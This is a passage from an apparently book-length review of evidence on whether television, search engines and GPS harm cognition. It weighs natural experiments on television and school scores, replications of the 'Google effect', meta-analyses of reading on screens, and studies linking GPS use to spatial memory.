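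## Natural experiments: television

Researchers could lend calculators to some classes and not others, but they couldn't keep television from a random half of a country's children. Many therefore asked children how much they watched and compared the answers with their school results. Several researchers interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Surprising Findings on Kids and TV* (1988) cited studies in which achievement rose with viewing up to about ten hours a week, then fell. But they agreed that intelligence, social class or family routines could explain the pattern just as well as television.

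Even the direction of such a correlation can depend on what a researcher adjusts for. The economists Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007) showed this in *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, using a 1965 survey of American pupils. Pupils with less educated parents watched more television and scored lower, which makes television look harmful, but pupils whose families owned more household goods also watched more and scored higher, which makes it look helpful. Heavier viewing was associated with better scores when the economists adjusted for family background but not wealth, and with worse scores when they adjusted for wealth but not background. Both associations were statistically significant, so a bigger sample would not have resolved the contradiction.

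### Waiting for a signal

Comparing children by when a television signal reached their town is better than comparing them by how much they chose to watch, because families had little control over when the signal arrived.

The simplest of these experiments began in 1973, when the psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams heard that a town of 658 people in British Columbia, Canada, was about to get television for the first time. According to the cartoonist McMillen's *The Town Without Television, Part 1*, a deep valley had blocked the signal and the residents had petitioned for one, so they had not rejected television. Williams's team, which nicknamed the town Notel, tested its residents that year and again in 1975, and compared them with people in towns that already had television.

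Before Notel received a television signal, its children were better than children in the other towns at thinking of alternative uses for an object. Two years later, they were no better, the Los Angeles Times reported. Before the signal came, Notel's adults also solved creative problems faster than adults in the other towns and persisted longer when they failed. The children's result is more informative because it includes a change over time, whereas the adults may have differed for reasons other than television. But a town of 658 has few children of any one age, and other events in Notel between 1973 and 1975 could have affected all of them.

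Gentzkow and Shapiro studied the arrival of television across the United States. Stations spread quickly after the Second World War until September 1948, when the federal regulator stopped issuing licences because stations were interfering with one another. It resumed in April 1952. Some cities therefore waited years longer than others for a reason unconnected with their children. Once a station opened, families bought sets quickly. Between 1949 and 1955, ownership rose from 8% to 82% among people who had finished high school and from 4% to 66% among those who had not.

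Large, rich cities tended to get television first, so the order was not entirely accidental. Gentzkow and Shapiro dealt with this by comparing pupils of different ages within each city. In a city that got television in 1948, pupils who were in grades 6, 9 and 12 in 1965 could all have watched throughout early childhood. In a city that got it in 1954, the sixth graders could too, but the ninth graders could watch only from about age three and the twelfth graders only from about age six. If early viewing does lasting harm, the twelfth graders in the second city should do unusually well compared with its younger pupils, and the first city should show no such pattern. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design.

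That pattern did not appear among more than 300,000 pupils. Each extra year with a television at home between the ages of two and six raised average scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, too small an effect to distinguish from zero. The data rule out a loss of more than about 0.03 a year. If the yearly effects simply add up, five years of early television would at worst have moved an average pupil from the 50th to about the 44th percentile. For reading, the estimated gain was 0.06 a year, and the data rule out almost any loss.

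This is the strongest evidence that early television did no lasting damage to young children, but it includes almost no children who grew up without television. By 1965 nearly all the pupils had been watching for years, so it only compares starting at two with starting at six. Preschoolers also may not have watched very much. In a small San Francisco survey from 1958, three-year-olds averaged 0.7 hours on a weekday and five-year-olds 2.3.

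### Different programmes, different results

*Sesame Street*, an American public television series that began in 1969, was designed to teach preschool children. Some stations carried it on UHF, which many households received poorly, and others on VHF, which was more reliable. Kearney and Levine (2019), in *Early Childhood Education by Television*, linked these differences in reception to census records. Where reception was better, children, especially boys, did better at school, as measured partly by whether they were in the right grade for their age. The estimates for later education and employment were too imprecise to show whether the benefit lasted. The Heckman Equation's *Lessons from Sesame Street* cautions against a popular reading of the study, which measured access to the programme and did not compare the programme with preschool.

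Studies of commercial entertainment have mostly found worse effects. In Norway, cable networks brought commercial channels to some municipalities earlier than to others. *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion* (Hernæs, Markussen and Røed, 2017) found that boys with more exposure during childhood scored lower on the army's ability tests for conscripts and were less likely to finish high school. Girls' completion rates did not change. The economists think light entertainment crowded out more stimulating activities.

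Italy had a similar expansion in the early 1980s, when Silvio Berlusconi's Mediaset network took over local stations and their transmitters. Until 1991 its channels carried no news, only soap operas, cartoons, quiz shows and other light programmes. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2017) uses the position and power of all 1,710 transmitters that Mediaset ran in 1985 to calculate the signal each municipality received, and the signal it would have received without mountains in the way. Two nearby towns at similar distances from a transmitter could receive different signals because a ridge happened to stand between the transmitter and one of the towns.

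Durante and colleagues then looked at how adults from these places scored on a 2012 international skills survey. For each standard deviation of extra signal, people who were under ten in 1985 scored about 0.25 standard deviations lower in numeracy and 0.2 lower in literacy. People who were ten or older then showed no clear effect. These losses are large for a few more years of access, since almost the whole country could watch Mediaset by 1990, but the estimates are imprecise. The numeracy result is compatible with a loss anywhere from almost zero to twice the estimate, and the literacy result could be due to chance. They got similar results from military tests of all Italian men born between 1973 and 1978, although those tests measured personality traits as well as ability.

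The most precise evidence of harm comes from Italy's later switch from analogue to digital broadcasting, which happened area by area between 2008 and 2012. *More Channels, Lower Scores* (Caria, Checchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Italian channels together showed 12.3 hours of children's entertainment on an average day in 2007 and 179.4 hours in 2013. Children aged 4 to 14 watched two of the new entertainment channels for about 5 minutes a day before the switch and nearly 30 minutes a day two years after it. They hardly watched the new educational channel.

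In its second year, the switch lowered pupils' scores by 0.08 standard deviations in Italian and 0.12 in mathematics. It raised the share of homes with a digital decoder by about 40 percentage points, so Caria and colleagues divide by 0.4 and estimate that the children who gained access lost 0.20 standard deviations in Italian and 0.30 in mathematics. A loss of 0.30 would take an average pupil to about the 38th percentile. Dividing by 0.4 assumes that the switch had no effect on children whose families already had a decoder.

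Millions of pupils took these tests, but they lived in only 16 switchover areas, and six of those had switched before the first test. To allow for this, the economists shuffled the switchover dates among the areas 200 times. About 1% of the shuffles produced an effect as large as the one found with the actual dates.

Britain went through the same change in the same years, but test scores there rose. *Television and Academic Achievement* (Nieto Castro, 2025) used switchover dates in more than 32,000 small areas and the records of state school pupils in England. Households went from five channels to up to forty and children watched more television, according to Lund University's *Can technological innovations in entertainment boost academic performance?*. Four years later, their exam results had improved, mainly among children from poorer families.

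| What arrived | Age at exposure | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American stations | 2–6 | School tests, grades 6–12 | +0.02 per year; losses above 0.03 ruled out |
| *Sesame Street* | Preschool | School progress | Better, especially for boys |
| Norwegian cable channels | Childhood | Conscript ability tests | Lower |
| Mediaset | Under 10 | Adult numeracy and literacy | About −0.25 and −0.20 per standard deviation of signal |
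| Mediaset | 10–38 | Adult numeracy and literacy | No clear effect |
| Italian digital channels | Primary school | Italian and mathematics | −0.13 and −0.15 after two years |
| Italian digital channels | Middle school | Italian and mathematics | −0.04 and −0.09 after two years |
| British digital channels | Up to about 11 | School tests | Higher, mainly for poorer pupils |

### What children gave up to watch

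A natural explanation for these differences is that television's effect depends on the programme and on what the child would have done instead. An hour of *Sesame Street* should help a child who would otherwise have done very little, and an hour of cartoons should hurt a child who would otherwise have read a book.

Programme content alone cannot explain the results. American children in the early 1950s watched entertainment such as *I Love Lucy* rather than educational television, yet starting early did them no measurable harm. The activities that television replaced seem to matter more. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a 1959 study of two similar towns in western Canada, only one of which had television. First graders in the town with television watched for an hour and 40 minutes a day, mostly in place of other entertainment. Compared with children in the other town, they spent 35 fewer minutes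 on radio, 33 fewer on play, 20 fewer on reading and films, and 13 fewer asleep.

In a 1988 review for the US Department of Education, Daniel Anderson and Patricia Collins similarly concluded that television had mainly taken time from films, radio, comic books and sport. "Kids weren't reading much before TV", Collins told a reporter. According to Mathis, their review also questioned the belief that television makes children passive or less imaginative.

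If displacement matters, children from the most stimulating homes should lose the most. In the American data, a year of early television had an estimated positive effect of 0.09 for children whose parents were unlikely to have read to them much, and a slightly negative effect for those whose parents probably read to them a great deal. Neither estimate is clearly different from zero, but the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance. Children whose families did not speak English at home also gained more in verbal skills and general knowledge than other children, presumably because television exposed them to more English.

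Age may matter for a related reason. In a later review, summarised in the blog post *Does television impair intellect?* (2007), Anderson and Marie Evans Schmidt concluded that entertainment programmes displace reading while children are still learning to decode words, when reading is hard work, but not once the habit is established. They also judged that entertainment television is harmful, and that educational television helps only in preschool and the first years of school. This age pattern resembles the calculator results, in which the clearest hint of harm was among nine-year-olds still learning to multiply. It also fits the digital switchover in Italy, where primary pupils seem to have lost more than older ones, although the difference could be due to chance.

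The Italian data also allow a more direct test of displacement. About two thirds of the primary pupils in the study went to school only in the morning and had the afternoon free to watch television, while the rest stayed at school. If pupils lost ground because cartoons took up their afternoons, the full-day pupils should have lost less in both subjects. In literacy they did, losing 0.03 standard deviations while the morning-only pupils lost 0.15. But in mathematics the full-day pupils lost 0.17 and the morning-only pupils 0.15. Unless the full-day estimate is wrong, something else must have hurt the full-day pupils' mathematics, perhaps less sleep or poorer attention.

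The findings from Italy and Britain are harder to reconcile. Nieto Castro attributes the rise in scores to television keeping poorer children away from friends who drank or took other risks. In a survey of 10- to 15-year-olds, nearly one in five had drunk alcohol in the past month, and after the switchover, poorer children spent less time with such friends. But according to Caria and colleagues, the pupils whose scores rose were 11, and presumably few 11-year-olds drank as much as the 15-year-olds in that survey. A drop in drinking may therefore explain only part of the gain.

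Caria and colleagues suggest that their younger pupils were easier to distract, that Italy gained far more children's programmes than Britain did, and that Italian children had more free afternoons. Age cannot be the whole explanation, because Italian middle-school pupils, who were about the same age as the British pupils, still did worse in mathematics. The difference in programmes is a more promising explanation. Nieto Castro states in *Television, time use and academic achievement*, an earlier version of his study, that the British switchover increased viewing without changing what television offered. Even so, if entertainment is harmful in itself, more hours of ordinary British television should not have helped anyone.

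Caria and colleagues cite work by Bai and others on a scheme that subsidised television in rural China, where more entertainment during adolescence lowered cognitive performance. In Italy, by contrast, people who first got Mediaset at 10 or older showed no such loss. Zha and Zhou (2025), in *The long-term effect of television on children's human capital development in China*, found that access to China's first national children's channel, which they treat as educational television, brought lasting improvements in non-cognitive skills. This is consistent with the idea that what people watch matters, but most of the other studies measured test scores rather than non-cognitive skills.

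So displacement is a plausible mechanism with some direct support, particularly for reading, but it is a poor tool for prediction unless someone measures the displaced activities in advance. Without those measurements, a researcher can attribute a fall in scores to television replacing something useful, or a rise to it replacing something harmful. Few people in 2008 would have predicted that the same technical change would lower scores in Italy and raise them in England.

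### Early viewing and attention

The Slate essay that contrasted television with the internet relied on a link between heavy viewing and poor concentration. A famous source for that link is a 2004 paper by Dimitri Christakis and colleagues, which reported, from a long-running American survey, that children who watched more television in their first few years had more attention problems at age seven. The differences in viewing didn't come from an accident of timing or geography, so the paper has all the problems of the early correlations. Parents might also have turned on the television to calm toddlers who were already restless.

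Other researchers have repeatedly challenged the result. In *Challenging the Link Between Early Childhood Television Exposure and Later Attention Problems*, McBee, Brand and Dixon (2021) analysed data on 2,108 children from the same survey in 848 different ways. They varied choices on which reasonable researchers differ, such as the statistical model. Only 166 of the analyses (19.6%) produced a statistically significant link, and most of those involved questionable choices. McBee and colleagues also list earlier evidence against the claim, including a 2010 reanalysis by Foster and Watkins and two meta-analyses.

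One in five analyses gave a significant result, more than the one in twenty that chance alone would produce on average. But all 848 analyses used the same children, so an accidental pattern in the data could easily appear in many of them. The analyses show that the 2004 result depended heavily on how the researchers chose to analyse the survey, so it should have little weight in deciding whether the fear was warranted. They don't show that early television is harmless to attention.

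### Scoring Winn

Children with better reception of *Sesame Street* did better at school. Marie Winn claimed that watching television damages children's verbal ability whatever the programme, and the easiest part of that claim to reject is that the programme makes no difference. If it made none, better reception should have left children no better off, or worse off if it led them to watch more television.

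Winn's claim about verbal ability is too strong as a general rule. The American rollout tested it almost directly for preschool children, whose later reading scores were, if anything, slightly higher. The evidence for it is stronger among children just learning to read. *Does television impair intellect?* cites a study which found that television's arrival in Canada lowered second graders' reading scores, although Anderson and Collins judged that any such loss was probably temporary. The losses in Italy were not especially verbal. The digital switchover there lowered mathematics scores at least as much as literacy scores, and Mediaset's estimated effect was larger on numeracy than on literacy. The American study also gives Winn a little support, because pupils with more early television read slightly fewer books over the summer, although that result is only marginally significant.

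A narrower version of Winn's fear was warranted in some places. She argued that viewing displaces more useful activities, and Italian primary pupils with free afternoons did lose ground in literacy once they could watch cartoons all day. The average loss was 0.15 standard deviations, counting pupils whose families never bought a decoder, which is large enough to matter to a school system. But Winn could not have used her theory to predict where television would do harm, because it did not distinguish the television that hurt Italian pupils from the kind that did not hurt American ones.

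### Scoring Postman

Neil Postman's main argument was about public debate rather than individual ability, so these test scores are not evidence for or against it. The quality of political argument is much harder to measure than arithmetic skill.

Durante and colleagues were mainly interested in television's effect on politics. Where Mediaset's signal in 1985 was one standard deviation stronger, Berlusconi's party won nearly one percentage point more of the vote in 1994, when he first ran for office. People who had been under ten in 1985 were also about 13 percentage points less likely to say they were interested in politics. The economists analysed many televised speeches and interviews and found that Berlusconi used simpler language than other party leaders. They argue that entertainment television left its young viewers less intellectually sophisticated and so more open to a simple message.

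Postman would have liked the result more than the explanation, since he did not want his case to depend on a loss of mental capacity. Other political scientists also doubt the explanation. *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Angelucci and De Sio, 2023) proposes that the programmes changed viewers' politics by promoting particular values, without making anyone less able to think. Viewers who were 55 or older in 1985 also moved towards Berlusconi, by almost 10 percentage points. Durante and colleagues attribute that shift to loyalty to Mediaset, which these viewers kept watching when it introduced news programmes that favoured its owner.

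The Mediaset experiment also fits Postman's theory poorly. In the 1980s Mediaset offered soap operas and quiz shows presented as entertainment, whereas Postman's complaint was about news, politics and education being presented that way. Research by the economist Mathias Bühler is more relevant to that complaint because it compares districts by the kind of television they received. The arrival of television reduced voter turnout only in districts that received public television. In those with private television, politicians were more likely to speak up for their constituents in parliament. Postman blamed the medium itself, which implies that television should have had similar harmful effects in both kinds of district.

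## Laboratory experiments and replications: search engines

Psychologists who study search engines have mostly run laboratory experiments, which allow random assignment but usually last about an hour, whereas economists could follow the effects of a television signal for decades. The psychologists' best-known finding, the "Google effect", is that people are less likely to remember something if they expect to be able to look it up. Attempts to replicate it have partly succeeded, but it is much narrower than Carr's fear that the web was weakening people's ability to read deeply.

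### The experiments behind the Google effect

The theory behind the Google effect came from research on couples and teams. In the 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Wegner observed that people who live or work together divide up what they need to remember. One partner knows the birthdays, the other knows how the boiler works, and each needs to remember only whom to ask. Wegner called this transactive memory.

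Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011), in *Google effects on memory*, proposed that the internet had become a partner of this kind, and reported four experiments. The first tested whether hard questions make people think of computers. Participants answered a block of easy trivia questions and a block of hard ones. After each block they saw words in red or blue and pressed a key to report the colour. A word already on someone's mind tends to distract them and slow their answer. After the hard questions, people were slower to report the colour of words such as "Google" and "browser" than of words such as "piano".

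In the other experiments, participants typed trivia statements into a computer, such as the fact that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. In the second experiment, participants who expected the computer to erase the statements recalled more than those who expected it to save them. Being asked to remember the statements made little difference. In the third, participants saw a message after each statement saying that the computer had saved or erased it, and they later recognised the erased statements best.

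In the fourth experiment, the computer saved each statement in one of six folders, and people remembered the folder more often than the statement. This looks like transactive memory, but the comparison favored the folders. The researchers reminded people of a statement before asking for its folder, and people could sometimes guess the right folder out of six.

The participants in these experiments did not use a search engine. A writer in The Psychologist pointed out at the time that people might have behaved the same way if they had written the statements in notebooks or told them to friends. Columbia University nevertheless announced, in *Study Finds That Memory Works Differently in the Age of Google*, that we forget things we are confident we can find on the internet.

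### Repeating the experiments

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments from those two journals. They chose the first experiment in each paper that had found a significant effect, so they repeated the word-colour test and not the three memory experiments. They expressed each effect as a correlation, where 0 means no effect and 1 is the maximum. The original effect in the word-colour test was 0.37. With 234 people, more than three times as many as in the original, the new estimate was 0.05, which could easily be due to chance. The data are consistent with a true effect of up to about 0.18, half the original.

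Sparrow objected that the test differed from hers. The replication team had received no materials or advice from the original researchers beforehand and wrote its own software. Sparrow's participants had to remember a new six-digit number for every word, while the replication used one number for a whole block. She had also collected her data in 2006, using a list of computer words that included the search engines AltaVista and Lycos.

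Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, took these objections into account by using a new number for each word and an updated German list that included WhatsApp. After hard questions, people took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to computer words and 825 to respond to other words. The results were about five times as likely if hard questions had no special effect on computer words as if they had one. Contrary to the registered plan, Hesselmann left out participants over 44, which reduced the sample from 117 to 89. But Shaw (2022), in *No evidence for priming computer terms and question difficulty*, also failed to find the effect, so little support remains for the claim that hard questions make people think of computers.

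These failures are not evidence about whether people forget what they save. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the 2011 paper with a single failed replication. That replication covered only the word-colour test, but the entry could give the impression that the whole paper had failed.

The memory result has held up better. *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information* (Schooler and Storm, 2021) found that people remembered deleted statements better than saved ones, but only after a practice round had shown them that saving worked. When the practice round showed that saving was unreliable, the difference disappeared. This makes sense, because people who don't trust the file have a reason to remember what is in it. But the 2011 study had no practice round, as McGill Office for Science and Society's *Digital Amnesia Has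 Been Exaggerated* notes, and it is unclear why the effect needed one ten years later. Researchers can often find some condition under which a failed result reappears, so it helps that Schooler and Storm got the same result in a second experiment, with ten different topics.

In *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025) examined whether people who save a shopping list forget only the items or also how they are related, such as which ones are fruit. They gave people a list of 48 words from eight categories to save, then tested them without it. Those who had expected to have the list during the test had paid less attention to both the words and the categories.

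However, a low score after a tool disappears may have causes other than a weaker memory. *Let it go*, which studied people who lost reminders they had come to trust, cautions that some of the drop may reflect the unexpected change or a habit of waiting for the reminder.

### Why the first estimate was so large

The original study's small size made the shrinking of the word-colour effect partly predictable. With 69 participants, a correlation is statistically significant only if it is at least about 0.24. If the true correlation is 0.05, any significant result from a study of that size is at least about five times the true value. Journals prefer significant results, so the first published estimate of a small effect tends to be too large.

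Camerer and colleagues found the same pattern across the 21 experiments. The average correlation fell from 0.46 in the originals to 0.25 in the replications. On average, the eight effects that failed to replicate shrank to almost nothing, and the 13 that replicated shrank to about three quarters of their original size. Researchers who bet on the results in advance gave the word-colour test roughly even odds of replicating.

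The paper stayed influential anyway. Hesselmann counted 1,296 citations by October 2020, two years after the failed replication, and noted that a European Union publication on harmful internet use had mentioned it. Something similar has happened with the idea that a nearby smartphone reduces people's attention even when they aren't using it. Žnidarič and colleagues report that this effect is often indistinguishable from zero in recent meta-analyses.

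### What people gain by saving

An experiment that tests people only on what they saved can show that saving harms their memory of that material, but not that it helps them learn something else. Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone (2015) also tested what people learned next. According to Scientific American, people studied a list of eight words in one file and then either saved the file or just closed it. Everyone then studied a second list, and the people who had saved the first file remembered more of the second list.

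The benefit disappeared when the first file held only two words, presumably because two words are easy to keep in mind while learning others. It also disappeared when people thought the saved file might not be there later. The Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information* reports that a second study, with 48 students, confirmed the main result.

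Trust in the file therefore seems to cause both the forgetting and the benefit, as one would expect if saving frees up effort. Whether saving is worthwhile depends on which list the person will need to know. These experiments did not test whether people outside the laboratory use the freed effort to learn something.

### The pooled result

Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with almost 31,000 participants. They describe the average effect as moderate, which conventionally means about 0.5 standard deviations. The individual results ranged from −0.85 to 4.38, too widely for one average to describe.

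One problem is that the pooled studies measured very different things. They include a memory-training programme for older adults and a comparison of exams on screen and on paper, neither of which tests whether people forget what they can look up. The average effect was 0.39 (margin of error 0.16 to 0.61) in the studies that measured behaviour and 0.73 (0.22 to 1.24) in those classed as measuring cognitive load. Gong and Yang checked for publication bias only by judging whether a plot of the results looked symmetrical.

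Region was the only characteristic that clearly explained any of the variation, about 13% of it. Gong and Yang conclude that North Americans are more susceptible to the Google effect. But the figure for North America is negative (−1.04), and in their scoring a higher number means a stronger effect, so the effect seems to have been weaker there than in the comparison region, apparently Asia. Gong and Yang also write that the effect is stronger on phones than on computers and weaker in people who know more, but their moderator analysis tested neither claim.

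A forecaster should therefore not treat 0.5 as the amount of memory people lose by using Google. Schooler and Storm's experiments are better evidence that the effect exists, but its size outside the laboratory is unknown.

### Searching and feeling knowledgeable

Researchers have found more consistent evidence that searching makes people overestimate what they know. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) ran nine experiments on this. Participants who had searched the internet for explanations then rated themselves better able to explain the answers to *unrelated* questions than participants who had not searched.

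The effect remained when both groups spent the same time and saw the same content, and even when the search turned up nothing useful. This counts against the explanation that the searchers had just learned more or had enjoyed getting answers. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated the effect in four more experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching.

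*People Mistake the Internet's Knowledge for Their Own* (Ward, 2021) found a similar effect on memory. As Nature reported, people who answered trivia questions with Google were later more confident in their own memory than people who answered without it. *Modeling Changes in Individuals' Cognitive Self-Esteem With and Without Access To Search Tools* (2025) interprets such increases in confidence as a sign that people see the internet as part of their own mental equipment. Ward's participants also overestimated how much they would know *without* the internet, which is a mistake even if, as Clark and Chalmers might argue, people are right to see the internet as part of their minds.

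The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. In Gong and Yang's analysis, the average effect in studies of confidence in one's own thinking and memory was 0.91 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.23 to 1.59. They placed the experiments by Fisher and colleagues in another group, where the average effect was 0.56 and the margin of error included zero.

This illusion also arises without search engines. According to *Too humble for words*, people rate their own ability to explain natural phenomena higher after hearing that experts understand them. This fits the theory of transactive memory, since someone with a knowledgeable partner can easily lose track of which of them knows what.

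Overconfidence matters more if people also learn less, and some evidence suggests that they do. KQED's *Recent studies on the “Google effect” add to evidence* describes five experiments, published in 2021, in which some people searched for a web page while others received the same text or a direct link to it. The searchers scored lower on a quiz about the page but were at least as confident that they had learned the material. Their task was closer to everyday life than typing trivia into a file, but the extra work of searching may have distracted them, so the result does not prove that they chose not to remember.

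Whether people think or search first also matters. KQED describes another 2021 paper in which people who attempted a programming task before searching Google did better than those who could search immediately. The benefit was larger for people with programming experience, another sign that prior mastery matters. In a 2022 study by the same researchers, four out of five participants preferred to search first. Trying first also seemed to help people in the experiment with a scrambled calculator.

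The research on writing did not settle whether Thamus was right to predict false wisdom, but the experiments on search support a milder version of his prediction, in which people learn from searching but overestimate how much.

### From an hour to years of use

These experiments are good evidence about what caused a difference during the session, but poor evidence that anyone's memory has deteriorated. A student who forgot a statement because the computer had saved it might have remembered it if the computer had erased it. The student put less effort into learning that statement, but could be as able to learn as before.

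Small decisions not to learn could still add up. Someone who looks up every date and place name for ten years will know fewer of them, even if they could learn any one in a minute. That could affect reasoning too, because people learn new material more easily when they can connect it to something they already know. But the loss might also be trivial. One of the facts in the 2011 study was the dialling code for Antarctica, and people may try harder to remember things they care about.

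A one-hour experiment can't settle which of these is more likely. A better test would be to ask a random half of a large group to avoid search engines for a year, then measure how well everyone learned new material that they didn't expect to be able to look up. Surveys in which people report relying on their phones are no substitute for such a test. According to the McGill Office for Science and Society, Kaspersky Lab coined the term "digital amnesia" from such surveys, in which it also asked people whether they used antivirus software, a product it sells.

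### Carr's claim about reading

Carr's claim about deep reading has to be tested separately from the Google effect. The closest experiments compare reading on screens with reading on paper. *Don't Throw Away Your Printed Books* (Delgado, Vargas and colleagues, 2018) pooled 54 studies with about 171,000 participants. People understood texts slightly better on paper, by 0.21 standard deviations, which puts the average screen reader at about the 42nd percentile of paper readers. The gap was larger when readers were short of time, and it did not appear in studies that used only stories. It also grew between 2000 and 2017, although people were getting more practice at reading on screens.

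This supports a narrow worry about giving pupils an important informational text on a screen. But the effect occurs while people are using the technology, and Carr predicted one that would persist when they weren't. Someone who skims on a laptop may still read a printed book as well as ever.

Altamura, Vargas and Salmerón (2023) came closer to testing Carr's prediction in *Do New Forms of Reading Pay Off?*. They pooled 25 studies, with about 470,000 participants, on the relationship between how much people read on screens in their free time and how well they understood texts. The overall correlation was positive but only about 0.05, and it was slightly negative among younger pupils and positive among older students. If heavy screen reading seriously damaged comprehension, we might expect a clear negative correlation at every age. But good readers may read more on every medium, which could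 hide some harm. Comprehension tests also don't measure whether someone can still concentrate on a novel for an afternoon. Carr's broad claim therefore remains unproven, and the evidence gives little reason to expect a large loss.

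## Testing regular users without the tool: GPS and autopilots

Navigation is a better case than web search for studying what years of reliance do to a person. Researchers can take the tool away from people who have driven with GPS for years, or from pilots who have spent most of their careers in automated cockpits, and test them without it.

### What people learn about a route

In 2008 Ishikawa and colleagues had people walk six routes. One group used GPS, another used paper maps, and a third walked each route unaided after an experimenter had led them along it once. At the end of each route, everyone estimated the direction of the starting point and drew the route. The GPS group did worse at both than the unaided group, according to the summary in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020). The unaided group had an advantage,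 though, because they were walking each route for the second time.

*GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reports that the GPS users also walked further and stopped more often than either of the other groups. The Psychologist gives the researchers' explanations for why the device made people worse at navigating while they were using it: they did not know it well, its screen often could not show both the walker and the destination, and using it led them to look down instead of around. Better phones have probably reduced the first two problems, but not the third.

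Other experiments compared guidance with planning a route from a map. *Smartphones and Cognition* describes one by Burnett and Lee, who had experienced drivers cross a simulated neighbourhood. Half could first study a map for as long as they liked. The others saw it for 20 seconds and then followed spoken directions. Dahmani and Bohbot list this among five studies in which guided travellers learned less about their surroundings. The map group's extra study time could explain the difference, but GPS does remove the reason to study a map. In *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools*, people whose device showed them the route just followed it, and afterwards recognised fewer scenes than people with a paper map.

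In a 2012 experiment by Münzer and colleagues, people who followed step-by-step directions made fewer wrong turns than map or compass users, but learned less about the layout of the area. Miola and colleagues reviewed six experiments on whether GPS use reduces this learning. Two found that GPS users learned less, two found no difference, and two found that GPS users did better on at least one measure. In one of the last two, people could still use the GPS during the test.

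These experiments suggest that people often remember less about places GPS has guided them through. As with the Google effect, this does not show that they have become worse at learning new places.

### Fifty drivers in Montreal

Dahmani and Bohbot tested how well people learn a new place. They recruited people aged 19 to 35 who drove at least four days a week in Montreal, and interviewed them to estimate how many hours each had used GPS in their lives. They then tested 50 of them, without GPS, in two virtual mazes.

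In one maze, twelve paths led out from a central platform, with landmarks such as mountains and pyramids in the distance. People saw the paths two at a time and learned which path in each pair led to an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently, so a path that had been on the left might now be on the right. Someone who remembered that the object was a little to the right of the pyramids could still find it, but someone who had learned to go left on seeing the pyramids would take the wrong path. Remembering places by their position among landmarks depends on the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Dahmani and Bohbot compare the habit of making a fixed turn to following GPS directions.

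Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did slightly worse on their first attempt at the new pairs (a correlation of −0.22). In the other maze, they noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26) and drew poorer maps (−0.22). A correlation of −0.22 means GPS hours account for about 5% of the variation between drivers. Across three measures of GPS habits and eleven of maze performance, nine of the 33 correlations were statistically significant by a lenient one-sided test, and all nine linked heavier use or reliance to worse performance. Chance alone would usually produce fewer, although many of the measures overlap.

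About three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot invited all 50 back. They had not planned a follow-up, and many of the drivers had moved away or could not be reached, so only 13 returned. Those who had used GPS for more hours since the first test had declined more on their second attempt at the new pairs (−0.68) and in map drawing (−0.52).

These correlations are much larger than the original ones, but they come from only 13 people. The confidence interval for the first runs from −0.91 to −0.10. With a sample this small and the adjustments Dahmani and Bohbot made, a correlation has to reach about 0.60 to be significant on a conventional two-sided test. Only four of the seven follow-up results that they count as significant reach that level. The pattern also changed. In the full sample, lifetime GPS hours were linked to the first attempt at the new pairs and hardly at all to the second, and in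 the follow-up this was reversed. The results for map drawing and landmark use were more consistent.

Poor navigators might also use GPS more because they need it, as Tufekci does. To check, Dahmani and Bohbot asked the drivers to rate their own sense of direction. The ratings barely correlated with lifetime GPS hours (0.07), so the heavy users did not see themselves as worse navigators. The ratings of the 13 returning drivers did not correspond to their GPS use either. Dahmani and Bohbot conclude that GPS probably caused the decline, though they caution against drawing strong conclusions from so few people.

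The check is weaker than it looks, because the ratings predicted maze performance poorly. Drivers who thought they had a good sense of direction made more mistakes on the new pairs, and the ratings did not predict any result in the other maze. People with weak spatial memory could therefore have relied on GPS more without rating their sense of direction as poor. Evidence that low maze scores at the start did not lead to heavier GPS use later would be more convincing, but collecting it would take far more than 13 people.

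### Larger samples and one attempt at a trial

Miola and colleagues pooled the results of 18 studies from a December 2022 search. GPS use had a correlation of −0.18 with knowledge of an environment (margin of error −0.28 to −0.08), which corresponds to a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. The correlation with people's ratings of their own sense of direction was −0.25. The correlation with wayfinding, meaning success in getting to places, was 0.07 (margin of error −0.28 to 0.41).

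None of these figures measures how much navigation skill people lose by using GPS. The first combines experiments on a single route with surveys of people's habits. The ratings may just show that people who feel lost use GPS more. Most of the wayfinding experiments tested people while they were using GPS, and Miola and colleagues note that there is little evidence on wayfinding without it. They also rated more than two thirds of the studies they reviewed at moderate or high risk of bias.

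A larger study did test wayfinding without GPS. In *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (2024), Yavuz, He and colleagues had more than 800 American adults play a game in which they looked at a map, closed it, and steered a boat to a series of goals. Earlier research found that scores in the game predict how well people find their way in real places. The researchers measured reliance on GPS with all but one question from Dahmani and Bohbot's questionnaire. People who relied on GPS more did not travel further to reach the goals, and the margin of error leaves room for only a very small disadvantage. The game tests planning from a map more than memory for landmarks, so both studies could be right, but the larger one gives little reason to expect a general loss of navigation ability.

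Evidence from older drivers suggests that self-doubt explains some of the link. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues, 2025) covered 895 people with an average age of 71. More frequent GPS users rated their own orientation ability lower but did no worse on tests of orientation and memory.

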